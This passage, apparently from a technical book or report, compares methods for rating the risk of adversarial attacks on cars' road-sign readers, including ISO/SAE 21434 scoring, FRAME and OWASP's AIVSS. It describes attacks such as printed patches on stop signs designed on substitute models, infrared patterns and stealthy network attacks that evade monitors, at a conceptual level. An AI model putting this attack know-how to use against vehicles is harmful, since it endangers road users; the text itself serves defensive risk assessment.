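The assessor can use a range instead. Here are three guesses for the targeted attacker's stop sign. Each altered sign counts as one attempt, and the 20 trials give an estimate of 0.10 with an upper bound of 0.28.

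| Attempts per year | Expected cases at 0.10 | Expected cases at 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (one in 20 years) | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 5 | 14 |

Running more trials would do little to narrow the annual estimate, because the uncertainty from the small test changes it by a factor of less than 3, while the guesses about frequency change it by a factor of 1,000.

The frequency of attempted attacks and their chance of success aren't independent either. Attackers are more likely to try a method they know works, so a published success on one make of car could raise both for that make. A count of attempts from before publication would then underestimate how many follow.

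Working backwards from the decision may be easier. If the manufacturer would pay for a fix to prevent one case of damage every ten years, and each attempt has a 0.10 probability of causing damage, the fix is worthwhile if there is more than one attempt a year. The assessor then only has to judge whether attempts are likely to be more frequent than that.

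## Rating feasibility and impact with the automotive method

Carmakers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 use a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). They rate the effort an attack would take instead of estimating how many attacks to expect each year. They assume that easier attacks are more likely, and combine the effort rating with the severity of the harm. UN Regulation No. 155 also makes a risk assessment of the whole vehicle a legal condition for approving a new model (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*).

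### From assets to a treatment decision

The standard includes a seven-step worked example about headlamps, which Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) retell in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*.

1. Identify the assets and the damage scenarios, which are harms to road users. The asset here is the message that switches the headlamps on or off. If someone falsifies it, the lamps go out at night and the car hits a tree.
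2. Identify the threat scenario. A false "off" signal reaches the headlamp switch.
3. Rate the impact. It is severe, because the crash could kill.
4. Work out the attack paths. An attacker could break into the navigation unit over Bluetooth and send false signals from there through the car's internal network.
5. Rate the feasibility of each path. This one is medium.
6. Look up the risk value, from 1 (lowest) to 5. Severe impact and medium feasibility give 4.
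7. Decide on the treatment, which means avoiding, reducing, sharing or accepting the risk. *Risk Assessment Graphs* mentions contracts and insurance as ways of sharing it.

For the targeted attacker's stop sign, the asset is the sign reader's output and the damage is a collision at the junction. The attack path starts with obtaining a substitute model and ends with attaching a printed pattern to the sign. When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example assigns the threat the highest of their feasibility ratings.

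Assessors rate impact separately for safety, finances, operation and privacy. For safety, "severe" covers deaths and injuries that people may not survive, "major" covers serious injuries that people will probably survive, "moderate" covers lighter injuries, and "negligible" means no injuries. The standard doesn't say how to weigh the four categories against each other. In their 2024 survey of camera attacks, Kühr and colleagues used only safety and operation and added a category in which targeted attacks rate worse than untargeted ones. That addition doesn't suit road signs very well, since missing a stop sign is dangerous whatever the car detects instead.

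This is the standard's example of a risk matrix, as Marques and colleagues reproduce it:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Companies may use a different matrix or a formula. Kühr and colleagues number the impact levels I and the feasibility levels F from 1 to 4, and their matrix fits this formula:

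risk = 5 · I · F / 16, rounded, with a minimum of 1

(The version printed in their paper multiplies by 5 after rounding, which would allow only the values 1 and 5.) Severe impact and low feasibility give 5 · 4 · 2 / 16 = 2.5, which rounds up to 3. The results match the standard's matrix except in two cells. The formula gives 1 instead of 2 for severe impact with very low feasibility and for moderate impact with low feasibility.

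### Points for the attacker's effort

To rate feasibility, many assessors use the attack-potential method, which comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. They score five factors and add up the points. Breier and Hou list the standard's example values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
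| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. The window of opportunity covers the access the attacker needs and how hard it is to get. More points mean a harder attack, so a total of 0 to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

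The vandal's paint scores 0 for every factor except the window of opportunity, where easy access adds 1 point. Feasibility is therefore high. The impact is severe because the painted sign is near a school. Together, these ratings give a risk of 5.

The standard also describes two quicker methods. The attack-vector method looks only at where the attacker has to be. An attack over a network has high feasibility, one from an adjacent network such as Bluetooth has medium, one that needs local access to the system has low, and one that needs physical access has very low. The other method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. It multiplies four numbers, for the attack vector V, the attack's complexity C, the privileges it requires P and the user's involvement U:

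exploitability = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

For a physical attack, V is 0.20 and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so the result can't exceed 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou therefore object that both methods give every physical attack the lowest rating, however easy it is.

A sticker on a road sign doesn't fit these categories, because the attacker touches the sign but not the car. For a severe impact, the risk is 2 if the assessor calls the attack physical, 3 if local, and 4 if adjacent. With the attack-potential method, the assessor at least has to write down what the attacker must do.

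### Two patches on a stop sign

Kühr and colleagues adapted the attack-potential method to cameras. They score black-box attacks 0 for knowledge, gray-box attacks 5 and white-box attacks 11. They score the window of opportunity by distance, giving 0 points to attacks that work from up to 100 metres, 1 for up to 10 metres, 4 for up to 1 metre and 10 for up to 10 centimetres. They leave out elapsed time because most of the attacks in their survey exploit hardware properties, which in their view distorts that factor's meaning.

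The ratings below are for two patches that could each cause a fatal crash. Someone with moderate skill makes the copied patch by following a published attack method on a substitute model. An expert who has the carmaker's own model makes the custom patch.

| Factor | Copied patch | Custom patch |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Proficient, 3 | Expert, 6 |
| Knowledge | Black-box, 0 | White-box, 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Up to 10 m, 1 | Up to 1 m, 4 |
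| Equipment | Standard, 0 | Standard, 0 |
| Total | 4 | 21 |
| Feasibility | High | Low |
| Risk with severe impact | 5 | 3 |

More than half of the custom patch's points are for the knowledge the attacker needs. If the carmaker's model leaked, the total would fall to 10, feasibility would become high and the risk would rise to 5, even though the patch and the car were the same.

The distance scores are questionable for road signs. Kühr and colleagues take the distance from the original experiments, so an attack can seem harder to carry out just because its inventors tested it in a small room. A patch that can only work within a metre would be useless against a moving car, yet it gets just 3 points more than one that works from 10 metres. In the standard, the window of opportunity concerns the attacker's access, and anyone can walk up to a stop sign. With 1 point for easy access, the custom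 patch would total 18, giving medium feasibility and a risk of 4.

How much an attacker must know about the system also strongly affected the survey's results. One sticker attack on object detectors received a risk of only 2, partly because it needs white-box knowledge. Kühr and colleagues placed five physical-world attacks in their high-risk group. All five use lasers, projectors or other light, and none requires knowledge of the system.

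Breier and Hou formalize the easier-method test. One attack path dominates another if it can cause all the same damage and doesn't need more of any of the five factors. A bag over the stop sign dominates both patches if the damage scenario is that a car enters the junction without stopping. The assessor can then leave the patches out of that scenario's rating, since the bag gives the scenario its highest feasibility. A scenario in which only one make of car fails needs its own rating, because a bag can't cause that.

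### Putting elapsed time back

Leaving out elapsed time makes sense for a laser that blinds any camera. Computed patches are different, because much of the attacker's effort goes into designing, printing and testing them. This is what happens to the two totals when the assessor adds the standard's points for time and uses its matrix:

| Time needed | Points | Copied patch | Custom patch |
|---|---|---|---|
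| Up to 1 day | 0 | 4, high, risk 5 | 21, low, risk 3 |
| Up to 1 week | 1 | 5, high, risk 5 | 22, low, risk 3 |
| Up to 1 month | 4 | 8, high, risk 5 | 25, very low, risk 2 |
| Up to 6 months | 17 | 21, low, risk 3 | 38, very low, risk 2 |
| More than 6 months | 19 | 23, low, risk 3 | 40, very low, risk 2 |

The copied patch keeps its high feasibility rating if the attacker needs a month. If the work takes five weeks, feasibility drops to low and the risk falls from 5 to 3. Feasibility can't be medium, because that would require a time score between 10 and 15, and the scale has no such value.

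The rating therefore depends heavily on whose time the assessor estimates. Breier and Hou rated an attack that uses electromagnetic pulses to get past a security check on a car's control unit. The total was 27 (very low feasibility) for the first person to develop the attack. For someone repeating a published attack, it was 11 (high), 15 (medium) or 21 (low), depending on access to the unit. The same attack could thus receive any of the four ratings. In evaluations of smart cards, assessors score inventing an attack separately from repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make this distinction.

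Breier and Hou recommend rating an attack's feasibility for someone repeating it, unless there is evidence that each new target needs the full work again. Cars can stay on the road for well over ten years, which gives attack methods plenty of time to spread. However, Hamon and Junklewitz found that, for patches, published code doesn't always save someone repeating the attack much time. A carmaker could have a competent outsider repeat the attack on the carmaker's product and record the hours. That would be better evidence than a guess, although one person's failure wouldn't prove that others would fail.

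### A total without a success rate

None of the five factors measures how often the attack works. The copied patch scores 4 whether it hides the stop sign from every car or from one in a hundred. Wang and colleagues found that most of the published attacks they tried on commercial cars had no effect, but an assessor who considered only effort could still rate them highly feasible.

Elapsed time accounts for an attack's failures if each one takes the attacker more time. If each attempt takes a day, an attack that works once in 20 attempts takes 20 days on average, which adds 4 points, and one that works once in 100 takes over three months, which adds 17. But a patch can stay on a sign for weeks, and every passing car is another attempt that requires no further work from the attacker. An attack that usually fails can then still cause a crash, and its failures don't change the score.

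A high success rate can also mislead an assessor. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the University of California, points out that attackers may avoid even very successful attacks that are conspicuous, expensive or hard to carry out. The points for equipment and expertise partly reflect expense and difficulty, but no factor directly measures how conspicuous an attack is.

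In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) simulated attacks on a car's internal network and measured how often seven monitoring programs raised an alarm. The best monitor flagged 99.9% of the data in a crude attack, but no monitor flagged more than 2.4% in a subtle one. The standard's matrix still gave both attacks a risk of 5, because both had severe impact and high feasibility.

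Their remedy starts from a formula that the standard offers as an alternative to the matrix, R = 1 + I · F, which uses its own numbers for impact and feasibility. They multiply by E, the share of the attack's data that the best monitor fails to flag:

R = 1 + I · F · E

The crude attack's risk falls to 1.01, while the subtle attack's stays at 4.91. The correction separates the two attacks, but it treats an alarm as if it prevented the harm. Whether an alarm prevents harm depends on how the car or driver responds, and how quickly.

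An assessor could multiply in a success rate in the same way, but it seems safer to report the rate next to the risk value. For severe impact and high feasibility, I · F is 4. If an attempt has a 0.10 probability of succeeding undetected, the result is 1 + 4 · 0.10 = 1.4, close to the bottom of the scale. Few manufacturers would accept a risk as negligible when one attempt in ten could kill someone.

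Schröder and Breier (2024) also keep their measurements separate in *RMF*, a framework for measuring risk to machine learning models. They attacked a road sign classifier by corrupting its training data. The attack took 21 steps, 1,037 seconds and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found no consistent way to combine these into one value for effort, so they report all three. They measure the damage to the model's accuracy separately.

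Ghosh (2024) takes the opposite approach in *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, adding an "AI robustness factor" to the feasibility rating. The dissertation applies TARA to a self-driving car's perception system and compares it with STPA-Sec, which starts from unacceptable losses and works back to the unsafe conditions that could cause them. Ghosh then combines ideas from both and rates the impact for different kinds of object on the road using real crash data, which are a better basis than opinion. The robustness factor also makes feasibility depend on how well the model resists attack, which the five original factors don't measure, although robustness is still only a model-level result.

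Perhaps the most practical remedy is Breier and Hou's rule that a component gets no credit for resisting an attack until somebody has shown that it does. They accept a written argument for minor harms. For more serious ones, they require a documented evaluation, or test results if a successful attack would also affect other vehicles or defeat a safeguard that others depend on. They wrote these rules for attacks on chips and say that attacks on sensors need their own interpretation, but the principle would still work for a road sign reader. The assessor would assume that the patch works, and lower the rating only after tests on the whole car at the distances where it has to brake. Since every car of the same make uses the same model, a severe impact would call for test results, and three runs in which the attack failed wouldn't be enough.

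### Accidents, attacks and exposure

Carmakers already assess accidental failures with HARA, the hazard analysis and risk assessment in ISO 26262, which rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (possible deaths). Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C1 to C3, where C3 means that drivers could hardly prevent the harm. Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the safety work must be. In effect, the assessor adds the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality control.

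Suppose a car misses a 25 mph sign near a school by accident. The result could be fatal (S3), but most drivers would slow down when they saw children (C2). A car might spend less than 1% of its driving time near schools while children are crossing (E2). The three ratings add up to 7, which is ASIL A.

An attacker who wants to hurt a child can choose the school, the sign and the hour, so the low exposure no longer protects anyone. Replacing E2 with E4 raises the total to 9 and the level to C. HARA covers accidental failures, so this isn't a proper use of it, but it shows how far a rating based on chance could underestimate an attack. TARA avoids the problem by using feasibility instead of exposure. Chance still plays some part in attacks, since a patch that stays up all week also affects cars that pass at night, when no children are there.

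Pavlitska and colleagues combine the two methods for a self-driving car's camera software. Both analyses start from the same description of the product. The team uses HARA to look for failures and TARA to look for threats, then compares the safety goals with the security goals. Pavlitska and colleagues apply the combined method to five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor performance on unfamiliar scenes and sensitivity to adversarial inputs.

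The paper's TARA rates the sticker that hides a vehicle from the software as high impact because it could cause a crash, medium feasibility because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and high risk. Its HARA rates the controllability of adversarial inputs as C3 because highly automated cars have no driver to take over.

The medium rating would be hard to get from the attack-potential method. Even a difficult window of opportunity adds only 10 points, and feasibility stays high up to 13, so the need to get close can't by itself lower the rating to medium. The attack-vector method would rate the same sticker's feasibility as very low if the sticker counted as physical access. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are their own judgement, made without incident data or a panel of other experts.

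Doing both analyses together can reveal a threat that a safety team might play down. When the software reports an impossible object, such as a false obstacle, the HARA rates controllability as C2 because a driver may be able to regain control. Pavlitska and colleagues consider the safety impact relatively low but the security risk higher, because an attacker could trigger such errors on purpose.

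### Criticism of the risk matrix

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) objects to risk matrices in general. They are popular in fields from counterterrorism to highway construction, but Cox finds little research that rigorously tests whether they improve decisions. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains Cox's proof that a matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

A two-by-two risk matrix might measure probability and harm from 0 to 1 and divide each at 0.5. A risk is rated low if both values are below 0.5, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. A risk with probability 0.49 and harm 0.49 has an expected loss of 0.24 and is rated low. A second risk, with probability 0.51 and harm 0.05, has an expected loss of about 0.026 but is rated medium. The matrix ranks the second risk above the first, although the first has nearly ten times the expected loss.

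Cox also describes "range compression", in which very different risks get the same rating. This happens often in the automotive method. For example, the vandal's paint, with 1 point, and an attack with 13 points both have high feasibility, so if their impact is severe, both have a risk of 5. A carmaker that can afford to deal with only one of them can't use the risk values to choose.

Multiplying the levels doesn't solve the problem, because their numbers only show an order. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher of professional information, criticises a matrix from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority for this and compares the mistake to claiming that 70 degrees is twice as hot as 35. The formula that fits Kühr and colleagues' matrix has the same weakness, because it scores severe impact as 4 and moderate impact as 2, as if a death were only twice as bad as a light injury.

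Practitioners reply that a matrix is mainly a tool for making decisions together. Talbot (2017), a risk consultant, argues in *What's right with risk matrices?* that a matrix gets people to discuss risks, which can be more useful than the rating itself, and helps them set priorities with some consistency. In *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2023) adds that many critics blame the matrix for flaws in how it is applied, perhaps because they have used matrices badly themselves.

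This reply has some merit for adversarial attacks, because without figures for how often people will try them, a carmaker can't simply replace the matrix with a calculated annual risk. But Cox's ranking error comes from dividing probability and harm into broad levels, so careful users can't remove it. The claim about consistency is also doubtful. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) discuss how hard it is to rate feasibility realistically and consistently, based on their first months of using the standard at a car parts supplier. According to Breier and Hou, Greiner and colleagues found that results often didn't reflect reality and that analysts understood the window of opportunity in very different ways.

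A carmaker can check whether its ratings are consistent by having two teams rate the same attacks separately. If one team thinks the copied patch would take a month and the other thinks two months, their risk values will be 5 and 3. The teams then know they disagree about a few weeks of work, and they can settle that by trying to make the patch.

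## Scoring systems that rank many attacks

The automotive method gives many attacks the same risk value, but other scoring systems use finer scales to rank a long list of attacks. One of the most detailed is *FRAME*, which Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University designed for owners who know their system well but have no training in attacks on machine learning.

### How FRAME calculates a score

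The owner picks one attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions that a language model has reworded to suit the system. Eleven cover how serious different results would be, 18 cover conditions that help or hinder the attacker, and four cover the model and its data. The answers about severity and conditions become numbers from 0 to 1. Software then follows six steps to score 78 kinds of attack, five of which are evasion attacks.

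1. Multiply the scores for all the conditions that the attack depends on, where a higher score means an easier attack. Then multiply by the score for access, once for a physical attack and once for a digital one. The result is F.
2. Take the logarithm of F (after adding a tiny constant, because zero has no logarithm). Rescale it so that the easiest attack in the list gets 1 and the hardest gets 0: feasibility = (log F − log F_min) / (log F_max − log F_min).
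3. Estimate the attack's success rate from published papers on similar attacks and models.
4. Multiply feasibility by the success rate to get a likelihood for each mode, and combine the two: L = 1 − (1 − L_physical) · (1 − L_digital).
5. Calculate the impact I from the severity of the results that the attack can have.
6. Multiply L · I · 10 to get a score from 0 to 10.

In an invented example for the road sign reader, the attacker designs a patch on a substitute model. The carmaker gives 0.5 for the sign reader's checks on incoming images, 0.8 for how easily an outsider could collect similar road photographs, and 0.5 for what the outsider knows about the model. Multiplying these scores gives 0.2. Anyone can put a patch in front of the camera, so physical access scores 1.0. Altering the image inside the car is much harder and scores 0.1.

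| | Physical | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| F for this attack | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| F for the easiest attack in the list | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| F for the hardest attack in the list | 0.0125 | 0.00125 |
| Feasibility after rescaling | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Success rate in published papers | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The combined likelihood is 1 − 0.68 · 0.28 = 0.81. If the carmaker rates the severity of a wrong reading at 0.9 and the impact equals the severity, the score is 7.3.

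### Problems with the formulas

*FRAME* prints a different formula for impact, in which s₁, s₂ and so on are the severities of the attack's possible results:

I = (1 − s₁) · (1 − s₂) · …

The text says that impact rises with severity, but this formula makes it fall. In the example, a severity of 0.9 gives an impact of 0.1 and a score of 0.8, while a severity of 0.2 would give a score of 6.5. The carmaker would then deal with the harmless errors first.

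This is probably a misprint, because the attacks that most worried the system's owners ranked highest in the one test the paper describes in detail. The correct formula is less clear. One candidate is 1 minus the printed product, which gives the 7.3 above. Another is (1 + s₁) · (1 + s₂) · …, which gives an impact of 1.9 and a score of 15.4 before any cap. The paper caps scores at 10 "to avoid invalid score values", which would be unnecessary if impact never exceeded 1. An assessor should find out which formula the software uses before relying on any score.

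Even with a correct formula, the impact rating can't distinguish between wrong readings. FRAME lists the same result for all five evasion attacks, a wrong output for inputs the attacker chooses. The carmaker therefore gives the same severity to missing a stop sign and to reading "45" as "40".

The rescaling in step 2 causes a different problem. In the example, digital access was ten times harder than physical access, but both modes ended up with a feasibility of 0.8. The access score multiplies F for every attack in the mode, including the easiest and the hardest, so it cancels out as long as none of the products is zero. The carmaker's answer about camera access then makes no difference. Because digital attacks have higher published success rates, the route that requires breaking into the car contributes more than twice as much likelihood as a sticker.

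The easiest attack in a mode always gets a feasibility of 1, even if good protection makes that attack very hard. If new protection made every F a hundred times smaller, every attack's feasibility would stay the same. A carmaker therefore can't use the scores to compare two cameras or to tell whether a camera has become safer.

An attack's feasibility score also depends on which other attacks are in the list. If someone adds a far harder attack, with an F of 0.0004, to the physical column, the patch's feasibility rises from 0.8 to 0.9, although neither the patch nor the car has changed.

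The third problem appears when an owner rescores an attack after retraining the model on attacked inputs, a common defence. Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score S by the success rate r that papers report for retrained models:

new score = S · r

But S already includes the old success rate. Suppose an attack scores 6.0 and used to succeed half the time. If retraining lowers its success rate to 30%, the score should be multiplied by 0.3 / 0.5, which gives 3.6, but the formula gives 1.8. If retraining has no effect, the formula lowers the score to 3.0 even though the attack still succeeds half the time. The formula is correct only for an attack that originally succeeded every time.

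This can change the ranking. Shapira and colleagues demonstrate the adjustment on software that scores customer reviews for an online shop. The scores of two evasion attacks fall from 5.984 and 5.593 to 1.795 and 1.678, moving the attacks from first and second place to fourth and fifth. If the attacks' original success rate had been 60%, the correct new scores would have been about 2.99 and 2.80. The first attack would have stayed first, and the second would have dropped only to third.

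### Success rates taken from papers

FRAME's success rates come from a database of papers published since 2010 in leading journals and conferences. A language model reads each paper and records the type of attack, the model attacked and the success rate. If any records match the owner's system exactly, FRAME uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the criteria step by step and gives closer matches more weight. For example, if the closest matches average 40% with a weight of 2, and looser matches average 90% with a weight of 1, the estimate is (2 · 40 + 90) / 3, or about 57%.

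Published success rates probably overstate how often attacks would work on a finished product. Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, and a search limited to leading venues may make this bias worse. Most papers also test research models, and when Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on commercial cars, most had no effect.

The commercial car tests suggest that published rates are not all too high by the same factor, so the ranking within each mode may also be wrong. The published rate for one attack, FTE, was nearly five times that for another, RP2, and FRAME's likelihoods would differ by the same factor if the two attacks were equally feasible. On the cars, FTE never worked and RP2 worked in one of ten combinations. That difference is too small to show that RP2 is the better attack, but FTE showed none of its large published advantage.

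Averaging success rates across papers adds other problems. The rates may be based on different units, such as altered images in one paper, video frames in another and whole drives past a sign in a third. A paper that tests many versions of an attack also produces many records, so it can have more weight in the average than a paper that tests only one.

The language model also makes mistakes. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. That average doesn't separate errors that would hardly matter, such as a wrong publication year, from errors in the success rate, which directly affect the likelihood.

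Published rates are still useful for deciding what to test first on a new product. Once the carmaker has tested an attack on its own cars, that result should replace the published rate, as should any direct estimate of how often the attack succeeds without anyone noticing.

### How well FRAME has been tested

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems: the review scorer, an email malware filter, a traffic controller for mobile networks, software that ranks images by quality, a controller for satellite beams, and a classifier that judges whether products are relevant. None was a safety-critical camera system. Online reviews can't be attacked physically, so the main example doesn't test how well FRAME scores physical attacks.

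Developers and researchers who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire and then saw the highest-ranked attacks. They consistently agreed that these were the most serious risks. However, FRAME is meant for people without expertise in such attacks, who may not know what is missing from the list.

Three experts in adversarial machine learning also judged the results. They read the description of each system and FRAME's output, then discussed them and filled in one questionnaire as a group. They gave the ranking an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. The scores of individual attacks averaged 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance.

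These ratings are weak evidence because the experts saw the ranking before they judged it. People who read a plausible list first will probably agree with more of it than people who first write their own. The experts also discussed the ranking as a group, so each system received one joint opinion instead of three separate ones. A better test would have each expert rank the attacks alone before seeing FRAME's ranking, and then compare the lists. Another would show the experts several rankings without saying which came from FRAME.

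The experts found one gap and recommended adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because a monitoring system might notice a large number. The number matters even more for a road sign reader, since each query may require the attacker to drive past a sign.

### Scoring attacks by their appeal to attackers

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* covers only physical attacks on self-driving cars. Chakraborty and Chen reviewed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 and sorted the attacks into eight categories by the means each one uses. They define risk as the likelihood that someone will use an attack in real life.

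They name seven metrics that affect this likelihood: the attacker's knowledge, the attack's effectiveness, its robustness to different conditions, its deployability, its stealthiness, its cost, and whether anyone has tested it on a whole car. They score only deployability, stealthiness and cost. High deployability or stealthiness counts as 1, medium as 2/3 and low as 1/3. The scale is reversed for cost, so a cheap attack gets 1 and an expensive one 1/3. The risk score is the product of the three numbers.

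| Category | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost (1 = cheap) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed images of road objects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patches | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage stickers covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D objects | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
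| Lasers and infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

Printed images rank first because anyone can print a picture of a pedestrian and pass it off as an advertisement. A patch is just as cheap and easy to place, but its odd pattern may attract attention. Camouflage stickers take more work because they must cover the whole object.

Chakraborty and Chen present the product as a probability because they say the metrics affect an attacker's choice independently, but independence isn't enough to justify multiplying. If attackers use a certain attack half the time, whatever its cost, stealthiness or deployability, the probability of use given all three is still 0.5, but the product is 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.125. The scores can therefore only rank attacks. Chakraborty and Chen also based the scores on their own judgement, and they say that finding the real values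 would take a user study.

The split between the top four categories and the bottom four is fairly stable. Lowering one rating by one level leaves any top-four category with a score of at least 0.22, and raising one rating by one level brings any bottom-four category to at most 0.15. But newer evidence changes some ratings by two levels. The infrared equipment that Zimmer and colleagues built in 2025 was cheap, quick to set up and easy to hide. Rated as low cost, high stealthiness and medium deployability, it would score 0.67 and tie with patches for second place. The low rating fits the $10,000 laser equipment in the same category much better, so giving both the same score is misleading.

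The stealthiness of printed images is also questionable. Fewer than half of the people Ma and colleagues asked expected to see pictures like the study's false road signs in daily life. If their stealthiness were rated medium, printed images would also score 0.67.

Chakraborty and Chen's policy brief divides stealthiness into two parts, whether people nearby might notice an attack and whether the car's operators might. An infrared pattern is invisible to a pedestrian but may be obvious to an engineer who looks at the camera's recordings. An attacker who wants to cause one crash and leave mainly needs to keep people nearby from noticing.

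The score leaves out harm. A poster of a pedestrian might make a car brake on an empty street, while a patch that hides a stop sign might send it into crossing traffic. If the assessor rates the harm at 1 for the poster and 10 for the patch, multiplying harm by the likelihood score gives 1 for the poster and 6.7 for the patch, which reverses their order. The score also doesn't account for whether an attack works, so a cheap, discreet patch that no car responds to would still get 0.67.

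### Ratings of exposure and severity

*A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) rates exposure and severity qualitatively. Its review of over 170 papers also covers privacy breaches, model copying, and poisoning attacks that plant a hidden trigger in a model. A list of things someone can put in front of a camera would leave out most of these.

Multiplying exposure by severity can give the same score to an attack with low exposure and very high severity as to one with high exposure and low severity. Separate ratings show the difference, which is useful because the carmaker might want to treat the two attacks differently. The first may need an emergency plan, and the second a cheap fix. However, separate ratings don't produce one ranked list unless somebody decides how to weigh them.

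Grosse and Alahi conclude that the field needs more realistic security evaluations, including more studies of whole systems and of whether attacks transfer between models. The lack of such evaluations also limits numerical scores, because a more elaborate formula can't make up for missing tests on finished cars.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security flaws, publishes a scoring system called AIVSS. The current version, 0.8, is for AI agents, which plan tasks and carry them out with software tools. It starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it if the agent's abilities could make the flaw more dangerous:

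score = (B + (10 − B) · A/10 · T) · M

B is the CVSS base score. A is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for properties such as acting without human approval, remembering past sessions and changing its own code. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 otherwise. M is 1 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection and 0.67 with strong protection.

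One problem with applying the formula to a road sign reader, which is not an agent, is that every attack on it would have the same A. This is because A is the sum of ten ratings that all describe the product. Differences between attacks could come only from the base score, the maturity of the attack and the protection against it. Suppose a patch has a base score of 5.0 and the reader can change the car's speed. The reader might get 1 each for autonomy, use of its surroundings and opacity, 0.5 for short-term memory and 0 for the rest, so A is 3.5. With a working demonstration of the attack and no protection, the score is 5 + 5 · 0.35 · 0.97 = 6.7.

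OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default value of T, partly because many attacks on agents are ordinary sentences that anyone can copy. That reasoning doesn't apply to a printed patch, which works on another car only if it is still effective after being printed and seen through a camera from a different angle.

The protection factor is similarly limited, because even strong protection lowers the score by only a third, from 6.7 to 4.5 in this example. OWASP set this limit because agents can behave in unexpected ways, and describes it as provisional. A carmaker whose new camera resisted a patch in every trial would want a larger reduction.

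OWASP's more widely useful advice is not to average scores and to treat scores within the same severity band as equal, so 9.4 and 9.7 are both "critical". In the review example before retraining, FRAME's third and fourth places scored 2.849 and 2.737, which are surely too close to separate as well. But the bands create the kind of error that Cox found in risk matrices. Scores of 6.8 and 7.2 fall into different bands, while 7.2 and 8.9 count as equal.

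### The same attacks in a different order

The table compares four attacks on the road sign reader. The FRAME column uses only the physical figures from the earlier example, with an impact of 0.9. The OWASP column uses an assumed base score of 5.0 for all four.

| Attack | Chakraborty and Chen | *FRAME* | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a false speed limit sign, designed on a substitute model | 1 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
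| Patch on a stop sign, designed on a substitute model | 0.67 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Patch on a stop sign, designed on the carmaker's own model | 0.67 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Infrared pattern on a stop sign, designed on a substitute model | 0.04 | 2.9 | 6.7 |

Chakraborty and Chen's scores separate attacks by the materials they use, so the two patches get the same score. FRAME separates attacks by what the attacker knows, so the poster, the first patch and the infrared pattern share one entry in its list. OWASP's formula doesn't separate any of the four attacks.

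The scores differ most for the patch designed on the carmaker's own model. It ties for second place in the first column, but FRAME gives it zero because a special rule excludes white-box attacks when the attacker sees only the system's final answer, such as the sign on a dashboard. The attack-potential method still gives a similar patch a risk of 3 out of 5. If the model leaked, the carmaker would have to change its answers in FRAME's questionnaire, and an attack that scored zero could move to the top of the list.

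These columns measure different things on different scales, so an assessor shouldn't average them. It makes more sense to test any attack that ranks near the top under at least one method, and to look for the reason when the methods disagree. The zero here comes from assuming that the model will stay secret, and the carmaker's security team can check that assumption.

None of the rankings includes crude attacks such as a vandal painting the sign or someone putting a bag over it. Chakraborty and Chen took their categories from research papers, and FRAME's five evasion attacks all require the attacker to know the model, query it or build a substitute. The assessor has to add the crude attacks, and for the road sign reader they probably belong at the top of the ranking.

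## Assessing a passport camera

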